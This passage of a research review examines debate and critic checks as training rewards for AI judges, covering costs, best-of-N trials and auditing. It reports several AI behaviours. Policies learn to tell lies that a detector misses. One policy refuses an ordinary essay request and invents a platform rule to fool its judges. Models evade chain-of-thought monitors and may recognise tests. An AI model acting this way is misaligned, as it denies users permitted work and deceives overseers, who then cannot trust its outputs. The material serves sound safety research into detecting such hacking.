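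The two tendencies also go together in models that were not trained this way. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) measured how often models adopted an answer that contradicted their own. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the same answer came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27 and 98 per cent. The suggested answer was right in half of the questions, so Opus 5 also missed useful corrections by resisting.

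Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when a challenge helps. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects when challenged, and *k* the share of right answers it abandons. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

When the small model Qwen3-4B could reply at length to "Are you sure?", its initial accuracy (*a*) was 0.66, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers (*c*), and it abandoned 13.6% of its right ones (*k*), so accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With the same *c* and *k*, the challenge would lower accuracy if *a* were above 0.76. When Lee cut replies to 96 tokens, the model corrected far fewer errors and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Whether a developer should encourage changes therefore depends on *a*, *c* and *k*, and measuring any of them requires questions with known answers.

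Lee's other experiment suggests how useful those answers are. Adding a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activations stopped it from abandoning right answers, but the rate at which it corrected wrong ones fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and its accuracy did not change. Lee then applied the pattern selectively, according to whether the first answer was right. When the true labels were used to decide this, accuracy rose by 6.9 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B. When a predictor's guesses were used instead, the gains were at most 0.4 and 1.0 points. The predictor was fairly good, but it recovered almost none of the gain for Qwen3-4B. The sizes of these effects may not hold for larger models or for models that reason before answering.

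### Substitutes for the answer key

One substitute is agreement among the policy's own attempts. *TRUER* (2026) groups the policy's sampled answers and has a model that does not change during training check the most common one. If the checker accepts that answer, every matching attempt earns a reward. If it rejects the answer, it checks the second most common one, and if the verdict is unclear, no attempt earns a reward. This approach works when the policy is usually right. If the policy's most common answer is wrong and the checker accepts it, training reinforces the mistake.

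Another option is to judge the objection instead of the answer. Shapira and colleagues argue that whether a change of answer is justified depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the new answer turns out to be correct, since good evidence can point the wrong way. To apply this standard, a judge could read the exchange and reward the policy for changing its answer after a sound objection and keeping it after an unsound one. Checking a single objection may be easier than solving the problem. But this reward would favour keeping a wrong answer whenever the objection was poor, and abandoning a right one whenever the objection exposed a flaw in the argument for it. The policy could also earn the reward by persuading the judge that a sound objection was unsound.

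A judge could avoid the first two problems by giving its verdict on the final answer after reading the objection and the reply. This is the rebuttal check, except that the policy may concede and correct itself, which is useful because a policy that sees its mistake no longer has to defend it. The judge can still make errors, and the policy now has the last word, which can sway a judge.

Using a judge's verdicts in Xu and colleagues' formula would be riskier. An answer that the judge rejected at first and accepted after a rewrite would earn 1.0, while an answer it accepted both times would earn 0.6. The policy could earn more reward by giving an unconvincing answer first and a convincing one second, even if both were wrong. The formula is safer with a judge if training updates only the second answer, which Xu and colleagues gave most of the credit.

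A developer can also train on questions with known answers and hope the skill carries over. Abbasloo and Cheng trained a Qwen policy on only 476 questions, and it then handled challenges better than the untrained model on nine public benchmarks, including mathematics and programming. All nine have checkable answers, so they cannot show whether the skill extends to a research proposal or a policy memo. The same training might help the judge, which also has to decide during a rebuttal check which objections should change its verdict.

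## What the extra evaluation costs, and best-of-N as a cheaper trial

Both checks require more text and more verdicts per training example than plain approval does. Because a training run scores many thousands of outputs, a developer needs to know how much each check adds to the cost of training, and whether a smaller trial could show in advance that a check is worth paying for.

### Counting the calls

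The table counts each text a model writes and each vote it casts as one call. It assumes that every verdict averages eight judge votes, as in the DeepMind runs, and that the policy's solution also serves as the case for its answer. The last column gives the total if the developer also runs the opposite speaking order to correct for a judge that favours one position.

| Reward | Texts written | Judge votes | Total calls | Total with both orders |
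|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 1 | 8 | 9 | No order to swap |
| Opposite-argument check, cases read separately | 2 | 16 | 18 | No order to swap |
| Both cases read together by one judge | 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Rebuttal check | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Rebuttal check with a reply from the proposer | 3 | 8 | 11 | 22 |

When a judge reads two independent cases together, the developer can reuse the texts in the other order and needs only eight more votes. Speeches that respond to each other can't be reordered this way, so the last two rows assume a new exchange in which the critic goes first and attacks the bare answer, which doubles the cost.

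The cost of a judge call depends on how much the judge writes. The judge in the DeepMind runs began by writing assessments of about 3,000 words, so eight votes could produce far more text than the solution they assessed. If the judge replies with a single word, its calls cost very little, and the total cost depends mainly on how many texts the policy writes. The developer doesn't need eight votes from such a judge either, because they can read its credence from the probability it gives to each possible word.

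The table counts calls for one scored output, but a policy learns by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. Suppose it compares eight, and the critic trains too. The procedure that Kenton and colleagues used picks either the proposer's turn or the critic's. On the proposer's turn, the policy writes eight solutions and a critique of each, and the judge casts 64 votes, for a total of 80 calls. On the critic's turn, the policy writes one solution and eight critiques of it, and the judge casts 64 votes, for a total of 73. If the procedure picks each turn equally often, training the proposer on eight solutions takes 153 calls, or about 19 per solution. A plain verdict takes 9 and a critic that doesn't train takes 10, so nearly all the extra calls come from training the critic.

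### Checking only some of the answers

A developer could run the check on a random tenth of the examples and use a plain verdict for the rest. This would reduce the average number of calls from 18 to 9.9 for the opposite-argument check, but only from 10 to 9.1 for the rebuttal check. Partial checking would therefore save much on the rebuttal check only if critiques take a lot of compute to write or the critic is also being trained.

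The benefit of debate is proportional to the share of examples that use it. For the larger Qwen pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, debate widened the gap between the judge's approval of right and wrong answers from about 34 points to about 62. With debate on a tenth of the examples, the average gap would be about 37 points.

Partial checking is weakest against a policy that has already found a trick. Suppose the policy can solve a hard question 30 per cent of the time, and can also present a wrong answer in a way that always wins a plain verdict but never survives a check. If the judge is otherwise accurate, trying to solve the question earns 0.3 on average, while the trick earns 0.9 when the developer checks one answer in ten. To make the trick unprofitable, the developer would have to subtract more than 6 points whenever a check overturned a favourable verdict. If the critic wrongly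 defeated one right answer in twenty, the penalty would lower the average reward for right answers by only 0.03, but the individual losses would be rare and very large, which would make training erratic. The developer would also need a plain verdict on every checked answer to know whether the check had overturned it.

Checking only the answers that the judge accepts can take more calls than checking every answer, because each accepted answer needs two verdicts. If the judge accepts 80 per cent of answers, the rebuttal check averages 9 + 0.8 × 9 = 16.2 calls, compared with 10 for checking everything. Selective checking could still catch wrong answers that the judge would approve, which is mainly what a critic is for, but it would never rescue a right answer that the judge rejected at first. Such rejections made up more than half of the Opus judge's mistakes when it read answers alone.

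It also matters which outputs the developer checks. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) examines which outputs to label when correcting a flawed judge. Outputs from a model already trained against the judge reveal errors that the model has learned to exploit, but not cases it has learned to avoid, such as good answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The paper's method therefore gives extra weight to outputs that the trained model rarely produces. A developer who can make only a few checks could follow the same logic by sampling from the current policy and including some of its unusual answers.

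A critic can also make evaluation more efficient by choosing what to check within an output. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic trains against the policy and an external validator checks its objections against the truth, so nobody has to list and test every possible criterion. The reported efficiency gain was 4.4 times for four-sentence texts and 5.7 times for eight-sentence ones. However, developers who need an AI judge usually have no such validator.

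### Reported costs of training

The team that trained a Qwen model on school competition problems published a rough estimate of its costs. In the longer version of its debates, the two players write six texts in total, including their hidden reasoning. Each text has at most 768 tokens, so a debate produces about 4,500. The players also read about 10,000 tokens of instructions and earlier text, and the training update processes about 8,000. Each step used eight debates on each of 64 questions, or 512 debates.

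| | Tokens per debate | Tokens per step | Price per million | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10,000 | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing | 4,500 | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Training update | 8,000 | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

The team rounded the total to about $2.50 a step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps. Its first estimates were about ten times too low because they left out the eight debates per question. Comparing four designs with three runs each costs about $3,000, and the team expected that a larger or newer model could cost ten times as much.

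This arithmetic leaves out the judge. One vote from a small judge would add little. With eight votes, each on about 3,000 tokens of visible text, the judge would read about 12 million tokens a step, more than twice as many as the players. The developer could avoid this by processing each transcript once and reusing the result for all eight votes.

Kenton and colleagues don't report the cost in dollars. They cut the proposer's learning rate to a quarter and gave it half of each batch. If its progress were proportional to both, it would need eight times as many steps, though real training doesn't scale so neatly. Because both roles share one set of weights, training one may interfere with the other, but separate models would take twice as much memory. All of these drawbacks apply only during training.

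The results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that replacing a full debate with a single critique can save computation. Their full debate needs five texts (an answer and four speeches), while a single critique needs two. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.846 after the single critique and 0.833 after the full debate. Adding a critique also raised the score more than using a bigger judge. When the judge read answers alone, replacing the 35-billion-parameter model with one of 122 billion raised its score from 0.661 to 0.801, still below the smaller judge's score with a critique. With a critique, the larger judge scored 0.847, so its extra size added almost nothing.

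These figures measure single verdicts. The researchers point out that speeches that don't change a verdict might still help in training, for example by giving the policy more varied experience. In the DeepMind runs, a reply from the proposer helped only when the judge was weak. A sensible starting point is therefore a single critique, with a reply added only if the judge often accepts bluffs.

### Best-of-N as a trial run

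Best-of-N lets a developer compare several designs before training on any of them, because it leaves the policy unchanged. Gao and colleagues found that it can produce the same rise and fall in quality as training, so these trials can also reveal judge hacking.

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment, 2026) extended the method to a whole exchange. Earlier debate experiments used best-of-N to find persuasive arguments and then measured the judge's accuracy. This one measured whether the selected answers were right, which is closer to what a developer wants from training. The method works as follows for each question.

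1. The debater model writes 50 answers.
2. It writes 50 critiques of each answer, which makes 2,500.
3. It writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, which makes 50,000.
4. The judge reads every complete exchange and replies "yes" or "no" to whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "yes", as a share of the two.
5. For each critique, the procedure selects the rebuttals with the highest scores. Their average score is the value of the critique.
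6. For each answer, it selects the critiques with the lowest values. Their average is the value of the answer.
7. It selects the answers with the highest values, and the researchers look up how often these are right.

Selection has to start with the last turn, because the value of a critique depends on the best reply to it. Suppose, in an invented example without rebuttals, that the judge gives answer X a score of 0.85 and answer Y a score of 0.75 when it reads them alone. One critique of X lowers its score to 0.80 and another to 0.30. One critique of Y lowers its score to 0.70 and another to 0.65. X has the higher initial score, but the procedure picks Y because Y scores 0.65 after its strongest critique and X scores only 0.30.

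The researchers can also vary how hard each player optimises. If the procedure draws *n* answers at random from a pool of *N*, allowing repeats, and keeps the best, the answer with rank *k* (where *N* is the highest) comes out with probability

(*k* / *N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1) / *N*)ⁿ

With 50 answers, the highest-scoring one is chosen 2 per cent of the time for *n* = 1, 18 per cent for *n* = 10 and 33 per cent for *n* = 20. The same formula works for critiques and rebuttals, so one set of samples is enough to measure the effect of any amount of selection pressure on either side.

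Writing the roughly 52,500 texts for each question cost about $500 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at bulk prices. Judging added about $3, because the judge, Qwen3.6-35B, wrote only one word each time. Writing a text cost roughly 160 times as much as judging an exchange. About 95 per cent of the texts were rebuttals, and without them the cost would be around $25 a question. A further turn with 20 samples per rebuttal would need a million more texts per question, which would cost about $10,000.

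One question therefore costs twice as much as the whole of the small Qwen training run. The method is cheap only compared with training a model as capable as Sonnet 4.6, which outside researchers can't do anyway. It also lets researchers reuse one set of answers and critiques for several designs.

### What the trial found

Gould and colleagues used 28 questions drawn from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step). To leave room for improvement, they chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly more than 5 but at most 60 per cent of the time.

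On the programming problems, selecting answers with the judge alone raised the judge's approval but lowered the answers' accuracy. On the puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy on both the programming problems and the proofs, largely reversing the harm from using the judge alone. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles.

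On the formal proofs, however, adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and the proposer won more often. This may be because the instructions required the rebuttal to defend the proof whether or not it was valid, and the judge could not run Lean. If the critic correctly objected that a cited lemma did not exist, the proposer could insist that it did, and the judge had only its memory of the Lean library to tell who was right.

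Longer exchanges also use more computation, which might help by itself. The researchers tested this by letting the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest exchange contained. Accuracy rose on all three tasks. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the proofs, so it is a better use of a developer's budget for that task. The general pattern also held on 30 questions picked at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right. On the programming problems, using a judge that reasoned before voting, with eight votes per exchange, changed little except that selection against the judge alone worked better.

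The sample is small. The researchers also made the debaters write without hidden reasoning to save money, so critics searched for errors in full view of the judge and raised several false alarms before finding a real flaw. By then, the judge had often stopped trusting them. A critic that could think first might have helped more.

#### Choosing the strongest critique

Selecting either the strongest critique or the strongest rebuttal, instead of using an ordinary one, made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. The invented example shows how an ordinary critic can lead to the same choice as the strongest one, since the average score after the two critiques is 0.55 for X and about 0.68 for Y.

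On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques helped because they more often gave a specific input that made the program fail. On another, no critique found such an input, and optimising the critic lowered accuracy.

In one of the five cases, the task was to find how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point on *N* arms of length *M* that meet at a centre. The wrong program used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), guessed from a single example. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6, but the correct value is 5, since the first step reaches one arm and reaching the other takes four more on average. A weak critique calculated 6 for this case, found that the formula agreed, and left the judge's score at 0.59. The strongest critique calculated 4, declared the formula wrong, and brought the score down to 0. The researchers count this as a successful counterexample.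 The chosen case does expose the wrong program, but both critiques miscalculated, and an error like the second could also have made a correct program look wrong.

Gould and colleagues acknowledge that optimising the critic may have a small benefit, which their confidence intervals could not rule out. Their estimates under strong selection are noisy because they depend on a few samples. A follow-up analysis in the comments on their post separates two ways extra critiques can help. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while favouring the most damaging critiques had very little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals.

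During training, a developer could divide the eight votes among four critiques of each answer, which would increase the number of calls per rebuttal check from 10 to 13. One misleading critique would then affect only a quarter of the score.

### Does the critic need training?

Fixed critics gave poor results in the DeepMind runs, which seems to contradict this and led Kenton and colleagues to conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. These were preliminary runs for which they give no figures, so it is hard to know how far to trust the conclusion.

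Best-of-N puts much less pressure on the critic than training does, because it can only select from what a model already writes. If a trick appears once in 10,000 answers, the best of 20 will include it on about one question in 500, whereas training can make the trick more common with every update. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise attributes the mildness of best-of-N to the selected outputs staying close to the original model's unless N grows exponentially. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it cannot show a policy learning one trick and using it everywhere, as the unopposed policy in the DeepMind runs did. A fixed critic might be good enough for a trial and still fail over a long training run. Gould and colleagues raise this possibility, and noticed that some of their accuracy curves with a critic were starting to bend downwards.

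The critics' instructions also differed. Those in the best-of-N trial were told to attack and never concede. The default prompt in the DeepMind runs was milder, and the critic often conceded early in training. If the critics that were not trained had a similar prompt, they would have kept conceding often, and part of the gain from training could have come from a better prompt without extra compute.

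The relative strength of proposer and critic may have differed too. In the trial, one model played both roles, so neither had an advantage in ability. In the DeepMind runs, the policy kept improving while the critics, which were existing models accessed through a commercial API, stayed fixed.

Related work loosely supports the idea that a fixed opponent eventually fails. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) trains a policy directly towards a higher score from a "critic", a model that predicts whether an attempt will succeed. On Game24, a number puzzle, the policy learned to exploit a fixed critic. Between updates 250 and 1,500, the critic's log-odds of success rose from about 3 to over 80, while the true success rate fell from 78 per cent to 0. Better fixed critics failed in the same way, and only updating the critic on the policy's latest attempts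 prevented it. Because this critic scores attempts, as a debate judge does, and doesn't argue, the result is at least as much evidence against fixed judges as against fixed opponents.

By the counts above, training the critic raises the number of calls from 10 to about 19 for each solution the proposer learns from, before allowing for a lower learning rate. It also teaches the critic to bluff. If a fixed critic worked as well, a developer could avoid both problems.

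To settle the question, a team could train the same policy on the same problems, with the same judge and word limit, in four ways:

- with no critic
- with a frozen copy of the starting policy as critic, under orders never to concede
- with the current policy as critic, under the same orders, but with no reward for its critiques
- with the current policy as critic, rewarded for winning

The third version separates two explanations that are confounded in the existing experiments. Its critic becomes more capable as the policy improves, but gets no training in persuading the judge. If this version did as well as the fourth, the critic would need to keep up with the proposer but would not need its own reward. If the frozen critic kept pace at first and then fell behind, each team would be right about a different stage of training.

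All four versions would need the same learning rate and number of proposer updates, since a slower run could otherwise be mistaken for a more robust one. Each version would need several runs that continue well past the point where accuracy without a critic starts to fall. At the Qwen team's prices, three runs of each of the four versions would cost about $3,000 in total for 100 steps. But accuracy without a critic was still rising after 100 steps in that team's runs, so a useful comparison would need harder problems and longer training. Runs ten times as long would cost about $30,000, roughly as much as 60 questions in the full best-of-N trial.

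## Whether to train on a check or keep it for auditing

A developer with a check has to decide whether to train on it or keep it for auditing. Using it in the reward gives the policy an incentive to argue honestly, but also an incentive to look for the check's flaws. Using it only for auditing creates neither incentive. The closest evidence on this choice comes from other tests that researchers have used in training.

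### A lie detector in the training loop

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, let a lie detector influence the labels that a policy learned from. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question about them, a truthful reply, and a reply that the background contradicts. In one example, a chief financial officer asks a company's AI app whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. According to the background, a faulty filter had recommended unsuitable material to children. One reply admits this, and the other says everything is normal.

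The detector is a simple classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is a lie, using the internal activations of a small Llama model as it reads the reply. The researchers trained it on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help label most of the rest. They simulated cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive ones, who review every reply that the detector flags. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers then trained policies on these preferences and had GPT-4o count the lies in their answers to new questions.

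If the detector catches a share *T* of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3*T*, which exceeds the reward for honesty only when *T* is below one third. A policy that could not predict which lies would be caught should therefore stay honest against a detector that catches 57 per cent of them. But a policy trained with reinforcement learning against such a detector lied in 93 per cent of its replies, because it had learned to write lies that the detector missed. A policy trained against a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies lied in only 8 per cent of its replies.

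### What decided between honesty and evasion

Cundy and Gleave identify three factors: the detector's accuracy, how much the policy explores during training, and how close it has to stay to an honest reference model. Each has a counterpart in a persuasion check.

With reinforcement learning, policies lied in more than 85 per cent of replies when the detector caught less than about 70 per cent of lies, and were mostly honest when it caught more than 90 per cent. Part of the protection came from the reward model, which had to learn from the labels which lies escaped detection, and had too few examples when few escaped. When the researchers instead trained the reward model on the detector's actual result for each reply, the policy became honest only if the detector caught more than about 75 per cent of lies, compared with about 60 per cent with the original reward model.

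A persuasion check often has no such buffer. In the DeepMind runs the judge's verdict was itself the reward, so the policy could learn directly from any weakness in it. The required accuracy may therefore be higher, and the judges tested so far are not close to it. In the larger Qwen pairing tested by Elasky and colleagues, the judge rejected only about 67 per cent of wrong answers even after a debate. However, the incentive to give a wrong answer is weaker with a persuasion check, because a wrong answer that passes earns about the same reward as a right one, whereas an undetected lie in the other setting earned more than the truth.

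Exploration mattered because it lets a policy discover which wordings the detector misses. Under reinforcement learning, the policy wrote eight replies to each prompt and received a score for each. The researchers compared this with direct preference optimisation, in which the policy learns from fixed pairs of replies and its own attempts are never scored. Policies trained with direct preference optimisation lied in fewer than 25 per cent of replies at realistic detector accuracies. Their lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, which suggests that they learned how often the labels favoured lies but not how to hide them from the detector.

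A developer could likewise use a persuasion check to label a fixed collection of arguments and train on those. But a policy that cannot explore will also find fewer good answers. Methods that learn from fixed pairs usually do somewhat worse than reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks too.

The third factor was a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which rarely lied. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak one the policy told undetected lies in about 90 per cent of its replies. With the weakest penalty, the policy's replies became formulaic, all opening with a note that it was responding with caution.

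This factor carries over least well. The reference model could read the right answer in the background, so the policy could stay close to it and still answer correctly. A developer who trains on a persuasion check wants the policy to become better than its starting point, and a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model would preserve its mistakes along with its honesty. The penalty may not stop judge hacking either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that policies trained with a similar penalty still hacked judges that scored without reasoning. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that strong penalties are practical for the largest models, whose developers have been weakening these penalties.

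The analogy is weakest on hard questions. In the lie-detector experiment, the policy always had access to the truth and only had to state it. A policy that cannot solve a problem can't do that, so a highly accurate check would leave it with little reward except from any remaining loophole.

The expensive labellers have no counterpart in a persuasion check either. They cleared truthful replies that the detector had flagged by mistake, but nobody corrects the result when a right answer fails a persuasion check. Cundy and Gleave tried a version without these labellers, in which every flagged reply got a low score. It needed about 48,600 fewer expensive labels and gave similar results over most of the range. But lying increased again when the detector caught more than 90 per cent of lies, because a detector that sensitive also flagged many truthful replies. They suggest that these false alarms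 taught the reward model what the detector reacts to. The results are preliminary, and one unusual run accounts for some of the increase, but they are a reason to track how often right answers fail a check, even if it catches nearly all the wrong ones.

### When the auditor falls for the same trick

The other evidence concerns the auditor. An obvious way to check whether a policy is hacking its judge is to use a better judge that plays no part in the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) tested this on general requests such as essays and advice. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold standard. They trained smaller Qwen judges on its scores, trained policies on the smaller judges' scores, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' outputs.

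Some of the small judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. Policies trained on judges that scored immediately soon received nearly the maximum score from their own judge, while the large model's scores fell. Using a larger judge only delayed this, and giving the judge a list of criteria for each request did not prevent it. Policies trained on the two larger reasoning judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, looked much better because the large model's scores rose along with the small judge's.

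The researchers then read the outputs. A user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy, trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refused on the grounds that the platform's rules forbade writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning what the user had requested. The large model accepted the invented rule as real and gave the output 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the large model's instructions several times to warn about the trick, but it still failed to detect it.

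The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 picked the policy's outputs over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time, which put an 8-billion-parameter model ahead of Gemini 2.5. The win rate was 39 per cent on the benchmark's harder prompts, and policies trained from two other starting models did not do as well.

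The judges' agreement with the large model on fixed outputs had not predicted these problems. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 88, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 86. Training with the 14-billion-parameter judge led to policies that the large model marked down, while training with the reasoning judge led to a policy that deceived the large model.

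The trick may have transferred because the reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning. When the researchers skipped that stage, policies again learned to hack only their own judge, and the hacking showed up in the large model's scores. A judge trained to reason like the auditor probably shares more of its weaknesses, so a policy that fools one is more likely to fool both. This cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had not taught the small judges anything.

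A second judge of the same kind is therefore not an independent audit. Kenton and colleagues suggested keeping a more powerful model out of training. That model can still expose hacking when it disagrees with the training judge, but agreement between the two is weak evidence that the policy is sound. A better audit would fail for different reasons than the judge does, such as a program that runs the code, an answer key, or a person reading a sample. Here reading the outputs was enough, although a reader might miss a subtler trick. None of these policies faced a critic, which might have pointed out that no such platform rule existed.

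### The case for each use

One view is that a check changes what the policy learns only if it is part of the reward. If an audit finds that a policy misleads its judge, the policy stays the same until somebody changes its training. Retraining with the same reward would recreate the incentive to mislead. The DeepMind runs with a critic support this view.

Training can also greatly reduce a behaviour that developers would otherwise only detect. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for covert actions, where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of tests for one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the other.

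The same result also supports the opposite position, that training against a behaviour makes tests for it less informative. OpenAI warned that its models may have become better at recognising tests, which would make the fall look larger than it was. It also found that rare but serious failures remained.

Both positions can be right, because training on a check can make misleading policies rarer while making the check nearly useless for auditing. Suppose that 20 per cent of the policies a developer might produce are misleading, and that a check catches 80 per cent of these and passes all the honest ones. A policy that passes then has about a 5 per cent chance of being misleading. Now suppose the developer trains on the check, which halves the share of misleading policies to 10 per cent but teaches the remaining ones to pass 90 per cent of the time. A policy that passes now has about a 9 per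 cent chance of being misleading, hardly less than the 10 per cent chance before the check.

The better choice depends on what the developer can do after a policy fails an audit. If the developer can discard the policy and easily produce another, keeping the check for auditing gives the lower risk. If every policy comes from the same reward and has the same fault, the policies will keep failing the audit and the developer will have to change the training anyway.

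OpenAI applies the second position to a model's private reasoning, also called its chain of thought. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend hiding this reasoning from automated graders, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easy to catch. If a grader penalises such plans, the model can earn the same reward by leaving them out. Cundy and Gleave cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the reasoning changed in this way to avoid triggering the monitor.

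But the same guidelines recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments, so OpenAI trains against cheating that shows up in actions and excludes only the reasoning from grading. A developer of persuasion checks can make a similar division. The judge in the DeepMind runs never saw the policy's hidden reasoning, so it remains available for auditing. An auditor could search it for a plan to conceal a mistake, or for a much stronger case for B than the one the policy gave the judge. Training may still affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce it and the visible text.

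Developers can let a signal into the reward by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function when Anthropic trained Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models. OpenAI also found that some of its graders had had access to chains of thought. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer assessed OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitoring and mostly agreed with its analysis. A short exposure may therefore do little harm, but a developer who does not know about it will trust the audit too much.

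### In the reward

Training on the check applies the most pressure and needs the closest monitoring. The most useful safeguard is a set of planted questions whose answers the developer knows but doesn't use in the reward. The policy answers them during training like any others, and the developer records how often it is right, how often the judge accepts its right answers, and how often the judge accepts its wrong ones. These figures help to interpret the reward, which the training runs showed is ambiguous on its own.

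| Reward | Accuracy on planted questions | Judge's verdicts on planted questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Accepts no more wrong answers than before | The policy is learning the task |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Accepts more wrong answers | The policy is hacking the judge |
| Falls | Rises | Rejects more answers of both kinds, but still favours right ones | The critic is winning more often, and the reward still favours the truth |
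| Falls | Flat or falling | Accepts right and wrong answers about equally often | The critic is hacking the judge |

The set of planted questions has to be large enough to detect changes in how often the judge accepts wrong answers. With 500 questions and a policy that is right 70 per cent of the time, the standard error of the policy's accuracy is about 2 percentage points. Only 150 answers are wrong, so if the judge accepts 30 per cent of them, that rate has a standard error of nearly 4 points. A rise of less than about 10 points between two such rates could be chance. Reusing the same questions at each stage reduces this noise, but the noise grows as the policy improves and gives fewer wrong answers to measure.

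Planted questions also have to resemble the other questions. If the policy can recognise them, it may be careful only on those. OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds beyond which work must stop. Even then, a stable result on planted questions doesn't rule out hacking on open-ended work.

Auditors can look for warning signs in the pattern of scores even without known answers. When Cundy and Gleave examined the policy that lied in 93 per cent of its replies, almost all its scores were just low enough to avoid an alarm, yet many were much higher than those of truthful replies. A lower alarm threshold would have caught many of these lies but raised more false alarms. If a developer rewards only margins above 0.3, a growing cluster of margins just above 0.3 would be similarly suspicious. A sudden jump in score would be suspicious too.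 In the reasoning-judge experiment, the large model's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, probably as the policy settled on its trick.

### As a filter on training data

A developer can instead run the check on a finished collection of answers, discard those that fail, and train the policy on the rest. The policy is never scored on its own attempts, so it has much less opportunity to search for loopholes. Cundy and Gleave's policies stayed mostly honest in a similar setting.

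For the larger Qwen pairing, keeping only the answers that the judge accepted after debate would reduce the share of wrong answers from about 26 to about 11 per cent. The remaining errors are likely to be the most convincing ones, because they survived a critic, and the policy would learn from them as if they were right.

Repeating the process restores the pressure, because each time the developer lets the trained policy write the next collection, filters it and trains again, the round favours whatever passed the previous one. A warning sign is a pass rate that rises from round to round while accuracy on planted questions stays the same. A person can also read some of the accepted answers in each round and look for a phrase or tactic that becomes more common.

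### On a random sample

If a check is expensive but hard to fool, such as a careful expert review, a developer can apply it to randomly chosen outputs. The policy can't avoid selection by changing how it words an output. But if these checks set the reward, they have to be frequent to deter gaming.

Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 replies, a tenth of which are lies. A lightweight detector, trained on 300 lies, catches 80 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of truthful replies. Finding the lies to train it and reviewing everything it flags takes 18,000 expensive labels, and the average reward for a lie is then −0.4. Spending those labels on randomly chosen replies would cover 15 per cent of them, and the average reward for a lie would be about 1.5, compared with 1 for a truthful reply. With these rewards, random checks would have to cover more than a third of replies to make lying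 unprofitable. The detector keeps its advantage only until the policy learns to fool it.

A developer needs fewer random checks if it uses them only for auditing. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the share of the judge's approvals that would fail the full check, and a few hundred outputs are enough to detect a large change. If that share rises along with the ordinary reward, the policy is probably learning to get the judge's approval in ways that the check exposes. The estimate stays unbiased only if the policy cannot tell which outputs will be checked. If the developer also uses the results in the reward, the policy will begin to adapt to the check, and the developer will need another source of evidence.

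### Held out

A held-out check never affects the reward, so the policy has no direct incentive to defeat it. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping at least one such monitor even when another is used in training. A developer could train on the rebuttal check and hold out the opposite-argument check, with the opposing case written by a model that isn't being trained. If answers increasingly survive rebuttal while their margins over the opposing case shrink, the policy may be getting better at argument without having better evidence. If both checks used the same judge, the held-out check would miss answers chosen to suit that judge's biases.

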